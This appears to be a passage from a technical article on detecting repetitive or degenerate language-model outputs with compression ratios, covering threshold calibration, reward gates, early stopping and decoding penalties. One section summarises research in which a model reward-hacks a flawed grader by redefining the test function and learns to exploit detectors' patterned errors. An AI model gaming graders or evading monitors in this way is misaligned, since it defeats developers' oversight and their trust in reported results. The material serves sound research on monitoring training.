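The choice of compressor can also determine whether the method works. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, the result was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF. FLIF usually produced the smallest files, but JPEG2000 did slightly better on house numbers when Glow was trained on CIFAR10. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later adapted the correction to diffusion models, which create images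 by removing noise step by step, and found that simplicity distorts their likelihoods too.

Serrà and colleagues tested only images, but they note that text compressors could supply the same estimate. Suppose a language model needs 1.2 bits per character for ordinary prose and gzip needs 3.2. The score is the model's figure minus gzip's, or −2.0. For a long loop, both need almost no bits, so the score is just below 0. For random lower-case letters, the model needs at least 4.7 bits on average and gzip about 5, so the score is at least −0.3. On these figures, a single threshold at −1 would flag the loop and the random letters and pass the prose.

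Fluent padding would also pass, because it scores like any other prose. The output "Thought process:" would pass too, because zlib expands it to 12 bits per character, and subtracting 12 bits gives a very low score. The shortest outputs would therefore look the most normal unless the developer also set a minimum length.

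## Setting a threshold and measuring its errors

A threshold for the compression ratio only makes sense relative to the ratios of good outputs for the same task, so a developer has to measure those before choosing a number. Luo and colleagues' threshold of 0.10 suited long maths solutions and Whisper's 0.42 suits short transcripts, but neither would work well for the other task.

### The normal range for a task

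In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) took 1,000 samples from each dataset, compressed each one separately with gzip, and computed the median and standard deviation of the compression ratios. Real code was much more compressible than real prose, with only slight differences between programming languages. For artificial languages generated from random grammars, the ratio rose from 0.11 for a language of 20 words to 0.61 for one of 2,000. The 20-word language compresses so well because it offers few ways to continue a sentence, and good answers to a narrow task could compress well for the same reason.

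A thousand good outputs are enough to estimate the median compression ratio but too few to set a strict threshold. If a developer wants to flag at most one good output in 1,000, the threshold depends on the single lowest ratio in the sample. Several thousand good outputs would give a steadier estimate.

It is safer to set the threshold at a percentile of the good outputs' ratios than to calculate it from the standard deviation. With an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold four standard deviations below the average is 0.29. If the ratios followed a bell curve, almost no good outputs would fall below that. But a few good outputs contain long tables or lists, so very low ratios are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

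The result applies only to the length and compressor that the developer used. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) compressed the same gigabyte of Wikipedia as one file and as separate pieces of 2,048 bytes:

| Compressor | One file | 2,048-byte pieces |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0.323 | 0.481 |
| LZMA2 (used by the program 7zip) | 0.230 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters | not tested | 0.089 |

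Cutting the text into pieces raises gzip's compression ratio by half and more than doubles LZMA2's, so LZMA2 compresses the whole file better than gzip but does worse on the pieces. With Llama 2 as the compressor, the average piece of Wikipedia has a ratio below 0.10, so Luo and colleagues' threshold would flag ordinary text.

Length also explains some figures that seem to conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives gzip's ratio on most text as about 0.33, while the separate human-written texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* averaged 0.541. No standard correction exists, because the effect of length depends on the data. When *Language Modeling Is Compression* cut up speech recordings in the same way, gzip's ratio rose only from 0.364 to 0.385.

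The right threshold depends on the format of the text as much as on its length. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) reports gzip ratios of 0.60 to 0.70 for web text and mathematical web pages, and 0.32 for code. The prose figures are high, probably because the researchers compressed short sequences of token numbers. They kept only synthetic training sequences with a ratio above 0.50. Applied to real text, that rule would accept typical prose and reject typical code, so a policy that writes both needs a separate threshold for each.

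Different languages can also need different thresholds. Text files usually store an English letter in one byte and a Russian letter in two. Random lower-case English letters have an average ratio of at least 0.59. A random Russian letter carries log₂ 33, or 5.0, bits of information in 16 bits of storage, so the minimum for Russian is 0.32. Gzip works on single bytes and achieves only part of this reduction, but a threshold just below the normal range for English could still flag many normal Russian answers. The 32-kilobyte window also holds only half as many Russian letters as English ones.

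Detectors that don't use compression have the same problem. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3 per cent of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. A much stricter threshold removed these errors, but the classifier then caught only 1.2 per cent of the machine-written texts. Within each of the five kinds of text, its scores ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly, so a separate threshold for each kind, as the paper recommends, would probably have worked.

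### Comparing human and model text

Human writing is easy to collect, but a developer can use it to define the normal range only if models and people write equally compressible text. One 2026 study found model text more compressible than human text, and another found it less compressible.

*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) used a collection in which people and models continue the same passages. Six models, two from OpenAI and four from Meta's Llama family, received about 500 words by a human author and wrote a continuation. The instruction, quoted in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), asked for exactly 500 words in the same "style, tone, and diction".

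Most human continuations had close to 479 words, but the models' varied widely in length. Hadad and colleagues therefore compared only documents of 466 to 489 words, the middle half of the human range. The model texts had lower compression ratios on average, meaning they were more repetitive, and their ratios varied more, especially at the low end. The full collection gave the same result.

As a reference point, the researchers made documents of 479 words picked at random from the collection's vocabulary. These were less compressible than either the human or the model texts, even when common words came up as often as they do in real writing. They were least compressible when every word was equally likely.

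Hadad and colleagues also compressed the first sentence of each document, then the first two, and so on. The human ratio levelled off, but after about 20 sentences the models' ratio kept falling, so the gap widened.

The gap was less consistent outside this collection. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia in which a language model rewrites and expands Wikipedia articles. Its articles were more compressible than the originals, most clearly at around 50 sentences, but the difference shrank towards 500 sentences. Hadad and colleagues attribute the shrinking difference partly to the model's tendency to rewrite mainly the beginning of an article. They also compared posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with Reddit posts from before 2018. The model text was slightly less compressible in short posts, and the difference narrowed after about 25 sentences. They suggest that the posts were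 too short for regularities to build up, and that prompts for casual conversation may have made the writing less regular.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, from October 2026, found the same reversed order in longer texts, with average gzip ratios of 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. The paper suggests that models produce predictable continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do.

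Other evidence about vocabulary suggests the opposite. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use more different words and phrases than models. The October study took its 200 texts from the M4 dataset. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) report in *M4* that the dataset's human texts have a richer vocabulary than the texts from any of the six models they analysed.

A difference in length is a more likely explanation. Most of the machine text in the October study came from BLOOMz, a 2022 model. In M4, a BLOOMz text contains 172 different pairs of neighbouring words on average, compared with 457 in a human text. The average human text must therefore have more than 450 words, and the BLOOMz texts may be less than half as long. The October study does not report matching the texts for length.

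Length alone could produce most of the gap. Gzip adds 18 bytes to every file and stores a table of its codes, which takes roughly another 50 bytes for a short English text. Those 68 bytes add 0.068 to the ratio of a 1,000-character text and 0.025 to that of a 2,700-character text, a difference of 0.043, compared with the reported gap of 0.046. But the October study counted 61.6 verbs per human text and 50.2 per machine text. This suggests the lengths in its sample were closer than the M4 averages imply, so length would explain less of the gap.

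The prompts also differed. Hadad and colleagues gave the models in their main comparison 500 words of human prose to imitate, while the models in M4 mostly got just a title or a question. BLOOMz also wrote its research abstracts with a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so removes some of the repetition that gzip would find. Abstracts were the only one of five kinds of English text in which BLOOMz used more different words and word pairs per text than people did. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues also checked a few outputs from each model and were prepared to drop any model that was visibly very repetitive.

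Hadad and colleagues' main comparison is the better controlled of the two, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* supports it. That study cut news summaries by people and six models to the same length, and the models' summaries were more repetitive as measured by gzip. Even at full length, GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words with a ratio of 0.42, while the human ones averaged 52 words with a ratio of 0.44. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the difference may have changed since.

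This disagreement hardly affects an alarm for long loops, because the differences are a few hundredths and all the ratios are far above 0.10. The differences matter for a threshold close to the normal range, where relying on human text could lead a developer to set it too high or too low. Another model's text isn't a safe substitute, because Hadad and colleagues found differences between the GPT and Llama families, and also found that training Llama models to follow instructions brought their text closer to human writing. The best baseline is a set of good outputs from the policy itself.

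### Good answers that look like loops

Some good outputs have compression ratios as low as those of outputs stuck in a loop. The estimates below assume long outputs and about two bytes per zlib copy instruction.

| Good output | What changes from one item to the next | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that the user asked for 500 times | Nothing | 0.01 |
| A truth table for ten true-or-false variables | One or two characters in a row of 45 | 0.07 |
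| A proof that checks 70 cases in the same words | Four numbers in 150 characters | 0.09 |
| Program code with one short method per data field | A six-letter name, used three times in 100 characters | 0.16 |

Each case in the proof is 150 characters long. zlib encodes the fixed wording as five copies, which take 10 bytes in total, and each of the four numbers in about one byte, so a case compresses to about 14 bytes. Seventy cases fill 10,500 characters, so Luo and colleagues' check would flag the proof even though it is correct and complete.

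A small alphabet can lower the ratio without any repetition, as with the digits of pi. For random binary digits, the ratio can be as low as 0.125, although zlib won't quite reach that.

The repetition detector in Cursor, an AI code editor, has raised false alarms. In the forum thread *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user asked for an internet address in binary. The correct answer has 128 digits, including a long run of zeros, and the detector cut it off. Cursor's staff agreed that this was a false positive and suggested splitting the digits into groups of eight. In another thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, staff wrote that loop detection can also trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

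Shuffling can help explain a low ratio. Hadad and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, compressed the text again, and used the rise in the ratio to measure how much the word order contributed. A developer can do the same with single characters. Shuffling a long string of random binary digits leaves the ratio almost unchanged, because the saving came from the small alphabet. Shuffling 1,000 copies of "The answer is seven." raises it from below 0.01 to above 0.4. A rise like this rules out a small alphabet as the cause, but the truth table and the proof also depend on order, so the test would not distinguish them from loops.

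Comparing a rollout with others for the same prompt is more informative, and training often samples several at once. If 15 out of 16 have a compression ratio near 0.08, the task probably calls for repetition. If 15 are near 0.40 and one is at 0.01, that one is probably a loop. The comparison stops working once the policy loops in most of its rollouts, which is when detection matters most, so it also needs a fixed threshold.

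Few studies report how often a compression alarm flags good outputs. The decision tree that used only compressibility to find web spam flagged 364 of 14,804 legitimate pages, a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the share of rollouts flagged, correctly or not, stayed near zero early in training, so false positives must have been very rare in that period. But the rule exempted every rollout shorter than 10,000 characters, and maths problems seldom call for long tables. A policy trained on a wider mix of tasks would probably trigger more false positives.

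### How many flags are right

If degenerate outputs are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 1 per cent of rollouts are degenerate, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are degenerate, and the alarm catches 90. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 others. Of the 189 flags, 90 are correct, or 48 per cent.

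In general, if p is the share of rollouts that are degenerate, r the share of those that the alarm catches (its *recall*) and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps r at 90 per cent and f at 1 per cent.

| Degenerate rollouts | Correct flags per 10,000 | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
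| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 97% |

Most of the alarms are thus false in a healthy training run, while almost all are correct after a collapse. A developer who tests the alarm on outputs from a collapsed run will greatly overestimate how often it is right in a healthy one.

When degenerate outputs are rare, reducing false positives improves the share of correct flags more than raising recall does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts are degenerate, and the detector catches 90 of them with a 1 per cent false positive rate, so about 48 per cent of its flags are correct. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 50 per cent. If a lower threshold instead cut the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 70 per cent, the detector would produce 70 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, and 88 per cent would be correct.

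A developer who only wants to follow the overall level of degeneration can correct for the errors. If s is the share of all rollouts that the alarm flags, then

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

In the first example, s is 1.89 per cent, and the formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 1 per cent, which is the correct value. The estimate is accurate only if r and f are accurate. If the flagged share drops to 0.5 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed false positive rate is too high for the current outputs.

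The overall false positive rate also doesn't show which kinds of prompt the errors affect. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts ask for long tables or repetitive code, and the alarm flags half of the good answers to those prompts and no other good answers. The overall false positive rate is only about 1 per cent, even though the rate for those prompts is 50 per cent.

### A test for the alarm

A useful test starts with a set of outputs that people have labelled without seeing their compression ratios. The set should include every kind of degenerate output that the reward could encourage, and more tables, proofs by cases and requested repetitions than a random sample would contain. The labellers also need to read a random sample of the outputs that the alarm did not flag to find out what it missed.

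Real loops may be scarce. If 1 per cent of rollouts are degenerate, finding 100 examples means reading about 10,000 rollouts. Developers can make extra examples by inserting loops of known length at the beginning, middle and end of good outputs. This shows how long a loop must be to trigger the alarm. The test also needs loops from real training runs, because artificial loops tend to repeat text exactly, whereas models often change a number or a word with each repetition.

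The number of labelled outputs limits how precisely a developer can measure an alarm's error rates. If the alarm catches 90 out of 100 loops, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent. If it flags none of 300 good outputs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce no flags only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 good outputs with no flags.

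The good and degenerate outputs in the test should have similar lengths. Loops often run to the length limit, while good answers stop earlier, and longer texts have lower compression ratios even when they aren't degenerate. Without matched lengths, the test would therefore overstate how well the compressor detects degenerate outputs. The developer can compare only outputs within a narrow range of lengths, as Hadad and colleagues did, or cut them all into pieces of the same size. Cutting every output to the length of the shortest would be a mistake, since it could remove the loops.

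The same test should include simpler checks. One could flag every output that reaches the length limit, another could count repeated n-grams, and a third could flag unusually low perplexity. To compare them, the developer sets each threshold so that every check wrongly flags the same share of good outputs, say 1 per cent, and then measures recall. If the length check alone catches nearly all the loops, compression adds little. The length check is unlikely to catch that many if the policy often leaves a loop and answers before reaching the limit.

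An evaluation should report recall separately for each kind of degenerate output. An alarm that catches 95 of 100 loops and 2 of 100 padded answers has an overall recall of 48.5 per cent. That figure doesn't show that the alarm misses nearly all padded answers, and it changes with the mix of test examples. Accuracy can be even less informative. Hadad and colleagues trained a classifier on compression and vocabulary features to tell human text from model text, and it was right 93 per cent of the time. But six of the seven sources were models, so if each source supplied equally many texts, always answering "model" would be right 86 per cent of the time.

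A second threshold, above the normal range, can catch outputs that are unusually hard to compress. Hadad and colleagues' random word lists suggest that it would detect some meaningless text that a low-ratio threshold misses. It needs a minimum output length to avoid flagging every short answer, and it will wrongly flag passwords, encoded files and long lists of names. It would also miss the repetitive gibberish that scored well with reward models.

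The developer has to repeat the calibration as training changes the policy. The normal ratio falls if rollouts get longer, and it falls further if the policy starts to write more code or put its answers in tables. Compressing pieces of a fixed size removes much of the effect of length, but not the effect of code and tables.

Recalibrating the threshold automatically on all recent rollouts would hide an increase in degenerate outputs. Suppose the alarm always flags the lowest 1 per cent of recent ratios. If loops spread to 30 per cent of rollouts, the threshold falls into the range of the loops' ratios, and the alarm still flags only 1 per cent. The new baseline should therefore contain only outputs that people have recently judged to be good. The original test set can still be used to check that the new threshold catches the old loops.

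## Acting on a flag during training or generation

After setting an alarm's threshold, the developer must decide what to do with the outputs it flags. The mildest response is to log the flag and train as usual, as Luo and colleagues did with their compression check. The developer can also stop generation when a loop starts, drop the finished rollout from the update, set its reward to zero, or subtract a penalty that grows with the amount of repetition. The remaining option is to change the probabilities used to sample the next token so that fewer loops occur. Only setting the reward to zero or subtracting a penalty directly lowers the reward that a finished loop would have earned.

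### ZAYA1's reward gate

The May 2026 technical report on ZAYA1-8B describes a *reward gate*, a rule that sets the reward of a flagged output to zero. Washbourne and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning on maths, puzzles and code, with rollouts of up to 81,920 tokens.

The check writes a rollout's token IDs as bytes, splits them into chunks with a fixed number of tokens, and feeds the chunks in order to a single zlib compressor. The compressor runs at its fastest level and looks back 1,024 bytes. After each chunk, the check makes zlib output any data it still holds, subtracts the fixed overhead of doing so, and divides the compressed size by the chunk's original size. It joins a short final chunk to the one before it, because the overhead would otherwise inflate the short chunk's ratio. If any chunk's ratio is below 0.05, the check sets the rollout's reward to zero, even when the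 verifier has accepted the final answer.

The compressor keeps its window from one chunk to the next, so it can detect a passage that repeats across a chunk boundary. But the window is only 1,024 bytes. ZAYA1's vocabulary has 262,272 tokens, too many for two-byte IDs, and if each ID takes four bytes, the window holds only 256 tokens. The compressor would then miss a model repeating the same 400-token argument.

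The threshold is also strict. If ordinary text in this format has a ratio of about 0.5 and a pure loop has a ratio of 0.01, a chunk drops below 0.05 only when the loop fills more than about 92 per cent of it. A long exact loop will usually fill some chunk completely, although Washbourne and colleagues do not give the chunk length. Small variations are a bigger problem. If a 20-token passage changes one token each time it repeats, a rough count gives a ratio of 0.06 or 0.07, which is too high to trigger the gate.

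It can also penalize correct answers. In some of ZAYA1's training tasks, the model has to predict what a given program will print, and the right answer could be several hundred zeros.

Gibberish needs a separate check because it may not repeat. As a rough measure of how many rare tokens the model uses, Washbourne and colleagues track the share of tokens whose IDs fall in the top 10, 5, 2 and 1 per cent of the ID range (the top 10 per cent is IDs above about 236,000). They write that a rising share often precedes other signs of failure. They only log this share, without changing the rewards, which seems sensible because a legitimate answer in an unusual script could also contain many rare tokens.

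Washbourne and colleagues report no comparison run without the gate. ZAYA1 did well on maths for its size, but without that comparison, the published results don't show how many loops the gate prevented or how many good answers were lost because of it.

### The gate's effect on a group of rollouts

ZAYA1's training samples 16 rollouts for each question and gives each one an *advantage*, the number that decides how strongly training makes its tokens more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). For most of the training the formula is

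A = (r − r̄) / r̄

where r is the rollout's reward, either 1 or 0, and r̄ is the average reward of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 rollouts are correct and one of those four is a loop. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.25, or +3, and each wrong one gets −1. If the gate sets the loop's reward to 0, the average falls to 3/16, the loop's advantage drops to −1, and the other three correct rollouts get +4.33. The gate therefore penalizes the loop as much as a wrong answer and reinforces the three good solutions more strongly.

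The table compares this with other responses to the same loop.

| Response | Loop | Other three correct rollouts | Twelve wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Subtract 0.5 from the reward | +1.29 | +3.57 | −1 |
| Drop the rollout before averaging | No effect | +4 | −1 |
| Set the reward to 0 | −1 | +4.33 | −1 |
| Subtract 2 from the reward | −9 | +7 | −1 |

A penalty of 0.5 still leaves the loop with a positive advantage, so training continues to encourage it, but less strongly. A penalty of 2 produces very large advantages because the formula divides by an average that the penalty has reduced. If only one other rollout had been correct, the average would be 0 and the advantages would be undefined. ZAYA1's training also includes a bonus for short correct answers, which the table leaves out. Washbourne and colleagues keep that bonus out of the denominator to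 avoid very large or undefined advantages. The bonus could not replace the gate, because with four correct rollouts out of 16 it takes at most 0.125 off the reward of a very long correct answer, which would still leave the loop with an advantage of about +2.5.

GRPO, the more common method, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards instead of their average. In the same example, zeroing the loop's reward lowers its advantage from +1.73 to −0.48 and raises the advantage of each other correct rollout from +1.73 to +2.08.

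The gate doesn't affect a loop that ends in a wrong answer, because the reward is already 0. Such a loop gets −1 like any other failure, so training doesn't favor a short wrong answer over 80,000 tokens of repetition. A penalty for looping would make the repetitive output score lower than the short one.

The gate's effect also depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all 16 rollouts are correct and one is a loop, every advantage is 0 without the gate. With the gate, the loop gets −1 and the others get +0.07, so the model learns to avoid loops from a question that would otherwise have had no effect. If the loop is the only correct rollout, zeroing it leaves 16 zeros and no usable average. ZAYA1 uses *dynamic sampling*, which normally discards questions on which every rollout scores the same, so the model would probably learn nothing from that question.

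A gate with poor recall can make the loops it misses more harmful than they would be without the gate, because it concentrates learning on them. Suppose all four correct rollouts are loops and the gate catches three. The average reward drops to 1/16, and the fourth loop gets an advantage of +15 instead of +3. Under GRPO, it would get +3.87 instead of +1.73.

### What an inaccurate detector costs

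A benchmark in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows how much detector errors matter, although it concerns a different kind of reward hack. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. Passing earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. With no detector, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs.

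The experiments simulated imperfect detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time and each flag deducts 3.0 points. A cheat earns 3.5 points but loses 3.0 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.8 on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time at the point where cheating usually took off, so they earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0, or 1.55 points, before any deductions. One in ten then loses 3.0 points to a false flag, which lowers the average to 1.25, still 0.45 points more than cheating.

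If the detector is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic gives 1.40 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work. The two are equal when the detector is 82.5 per cent accurate. If the model solves only 20 per cent of the problems, as it did at the start of training, they are equal only at 90 per cent. Harder problems therefore require a more accurate detector. Wong and colleagues also found that, with no detector, the model learned to cheat in 60 per cent of runs on an easier set of problems, instead of in all of them.

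A gate penalises honest work less than a subtracted penalty does here. If a flag only cancels the 3.0 points for passing, a false flag doesn't lower the reward of an honest attempt that failed. Honest work then earns about 1.45 points with the 90 per cent detector, and the break-even accuracy drops from 82.5 to about 74 per cent.

Real detectors did worse than these calculations suggest. Wong and colleagues tested language-model judges and *probes* (small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations). Both suppressed cheating less well than simulated detectors of the same or lower accuracy, because their errors followed patterns that the policy could learn to exploit. A compression alarm's errors also follow patterns, since it misses practically every reworded loop rather than a random tenth of all loops.

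The researchers also compared three ways of using a detector: a penalty proportional to its score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and *screening*, which drops flagged rollouts from training. Penalties that were small or seldom applied did not stop the cheating. Those that made up a larger part of the total reward stopped it more often, but when the penalty was proportional to the score and had twice the weight of the reward for passing, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Screening avoided the pressure of a large penalty, but cheating rollouts that the detector missed still received full reward, and with judges it worked no better than a penalty.

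Screening also shrinks the batch. Suppose 60 per cent of 256 rollouts are loops and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. Training then uses about 118 rollouts, and each of the 15 or so missed loops counts for more than twice as much as it would in a full batch.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* studies a similar problem with the same small model and programming loophole. It reports that the best methods matched training without the loophole and did not significantly increase cheating, but it also warns that detectors are imperfect and that results differ widely between runs. A single successful run with a gate is therefore weak evidence that the gate works.

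Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive detector, which catches most hacks but raises more false flags. ZAYA1's threshold of 0.05 is cautious, so it raises fewer false flags but misses more hacks. A policy can still learn when some false flags fall at random, but those of a compression gate fall on tables, case-by-case proofs and requested repetition. If the gate zeroes the reward for nearly every good answer of that kind, the policy learns to stop giving such answers, and more training makes this worse. A cautious threshold is therefore probably better for a gate, while a sensitive one does little harm on a chart used only for monitoring.

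### Stopping a rollout early

A gate acts only after the model has finished writing, so a loop of 30,000 tokens has already used computing time, and those tokens still go into the update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's report on its large reasoning model, describes a rule that acts sooner, halting generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99. Such a stretch has a code length of at most about 44 bits, whereas ordinary prose of the same length would take 15,000 bits at 5 bits per token.

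The team found that complex prompts could produce extremely long, repetitive responses. Training on these responses produced large gradients, and therefore large changes to the model's parameters, which threatened to destabilise the model. The team wanted to stop repetitive loops early rather than penalise the text afterwards. It based its stopping rule on token probabilities because simple string matching missed loops that varied their wording. The rule also let the system generate rollouts faster.

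A later problem in the same project shows why penalising long loops can be risky. MiniMax raised the length limit in steps from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and late in each step the ends of responses became garbled. The team's explanation is that wrong responses grew longer much faster than right ones and often hit the limit. Text at late positions therefore mostly had a negative advantage, so updates there pushed the model away from what it had written without pushing it towards anything better. To fix this, the team halted loops early, changed how training averages over tokens and responses, and limited the size of single updates.

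ZAYA1's gate produces more long responses with negative advantages, because it moves correct responses that loop from +3 to −1. The −1 applies to every token, including the sensible steps before the loop. The loop tokens may get the weakest push. In a standard update, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a loop token with probability 0.99 and 0.5 for an uncertain token with probability 0.5, so 50 such loop tokens get the same total push as one uncertain token. Thousands of loop tokens can still add up to a large total push.

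MiniMax's rule catches only loops whose tokens are nearly certain, because one token with a probability of 0.99 or less restarts the count. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.9975 and the model samples freely, it will pick a different token about once in 400 tokens, and its chance of getting through 3,000 tokens without a break is less than one in 1,000. At a probability of 0.99999, the chance is 97 per cent. A numbered loop could also escape the rule if each line contains a token with a probability of 0.99 or less.

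Halting also cuts off outputs whose loops would have ended by themselves. If a maths solution would repeat one sentence for several thousand words and then give the right answer, halting would stop it before the answer, and the verifier would normally give it 0. This is the same reward as under a gate and takes less computing time, but it prevents the model from recovering from the loop.

### Shortening later rollouts

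A flag can also change the length limit for later rollouts. *ShortOPD* removed a quarter of a language model's layers to reduce the compute needed to run it, then trained the pruned model to match the original's predictions on the pruned model's own outputs. At first, 55 to 75 per cent of those outputs ended in a loop.

The detector for short-period loops requires the output to end in a stretch where at least 90 per cent of the tokens match the token one period earlier. The stretch must contain at least three cycles and 128 tokens. In a short output, 64 tokens are enough if they make up 30 per cent of it.

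The flagged share then controls the limit:

- if a running average of the flagged share exceeds 45 per cent, the limit moves towards 1.15 times the average length before the loops begin
- if it is below 20 per cent, and more than 10 per cent of the outputs reach the limit without looping, the limit moves towards 1.25 times its current value

The token limit dropped from 2,048 to 1,024 early in training and later returned to 2,048. The run took 8.5 hours, compared with 11.1 hours at a fixed limit of 2,048 and 35.9 hours at 8,192. It also used 71 per cent fewer tokens than the run at 8,192. The average score across eight kinds of task was one to two points lower than with either fixed limit.

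*ShortOPD* leaves the training objective unchanged, so any remaining loops still go into the update. They contribute little, because the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions was about 35 times smaller on looping tokens than on ordinary ones. The method compares the two models' full sets of next-token probabilities and trains the student to match the teacher, so a token has no further effect once the models agree on it. In its experiments, looping subsided after about 80 steps even with a fixed limit. Loops are therefore mainly a waste of computing time with this method, but they can take over training with the reward used by Luo and colleagues, whose students collapsed into loops. That reward compares the models only on the token the student chose, so even a small surplus makes the loop more likely.

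### The LZ penalty

Instead of dealing with loops after they start, a developer can make them less likely while the model writes. Ginart and colleagues built a penalty for this from the LZSS costs of copies and literals. Before the model draws a token, a program works out how much each possible next token would add to the compressed size of the recent text, and adjusts the token's logit accordingly:

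new logit = logit + α Δ

The value of Δ, in bits, depends on the token:

- log |A| if it does not occur in the window, where |A| is the size of the vocabulary
- log δ if it last occurred δ tokens back but does not continue the current copy
- log(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l d)) − 1 if it extends a copy of l tokens from d tokens back

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an unseen token gets about +17. A token that continues a copy gets between −1 and 0. Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15; 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They used a window of 512 tokens and matched the most recent 32 tokens against it.

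At these settings, an unseen token's logit can gain at most 0.15 × 18, or 2.7, relative to that of a token that continues a copy. Since probabilities depend exponentially on logits, this multiplies the unseen token's odds by about 15. If the copy's next token has a probability of 0.90 and an unseen token has 0.05, the odds for the copy drop from 18:1 to about 1.2:1. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.0005, the odds drop from about 2,000:1 to 134:1, and the loop almost certainly continues.

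In Ginart and colleagues' formula, the penalty depends mainly on whether a token continues a copy at all. Once a copy has begun, its length can change Δ by at most 1 bit, or 0.15 after scaling. This seems to contradict their statement that the penalty grows quickly with the length of the match.

Tests of the LZ penalty used two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on graduate-level science questions and competition maths. An output counted as a loop if it contained a string that occurred at least 20 times and a judge model also classified it as a loop. With the penalty, almost no outputs looped and accuracy did not fall, even at temperature 0.

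Two standard penalties did worse. With the repetition penalty, which ignores how often a token has occurred, up to about 4 per cent of outputs still looped at low temperatures, even at its best settings. The frequency penalty lowers a token's logit in proportion to its count so far. In a reasoning trace of many thousand tokens, it eventually makes spaces, full stops and other essential tokens almost impossible to use. The model then repeats some other token until the penalty makes that one unlikely too, and moves on to the next. In the worst cases, strong settings of either penalty made more than 80 per cent of QwQ-32B's answers to the maths problems loop.

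The extra computation slowed generation by 0.55 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.03 per cent for one with 32 billion.

### When a loop becomes inescapable

A penalty that prevents loops may still be unable to end one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied what happens after a loop has started. Many programs use *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. If p is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, that token is the only one left. When this happens at every token of the repeated passage, the loop is *locked* and the model cannot leave it.

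Chen and Wang gave eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times, and calculated which loops were locked, meaning that sampling could not leave them. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions. Without top-p or a similar cut-off, none ever locked, because every token keeps some probability.

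A tiny chance of escaping a loop doesn't help much in practice. At a temperature of 0.6 with no sampling cut-off, 53 of one model's 360 structured outputs, such as lists and tables, looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 at its usual settings. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24.

A penalty with a maximum size, such as the LZ penalty, only raises the probability at which a loop locks. With top-p at 0.95, the setting Ginart and colleagues used, the LZ penalty's maximum of 2.7 raises that probability from 0.95 to about 0.9965. Chen and Wang found that after 200 repetitions a typical token in a loop had log-odds between 6 and 18, depending on the model, and a log-odds of 6 is already a probability of 0.9975. The LZ penalty therefore probably could not free a model from a long-established loop, though this is only a calculation, because Chen and Wang's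 main experiments don't include the penalty. Its good results are compatible with this, because it acts from the second copy onwards, when the model gives the repeated tokens much lower probabilities.

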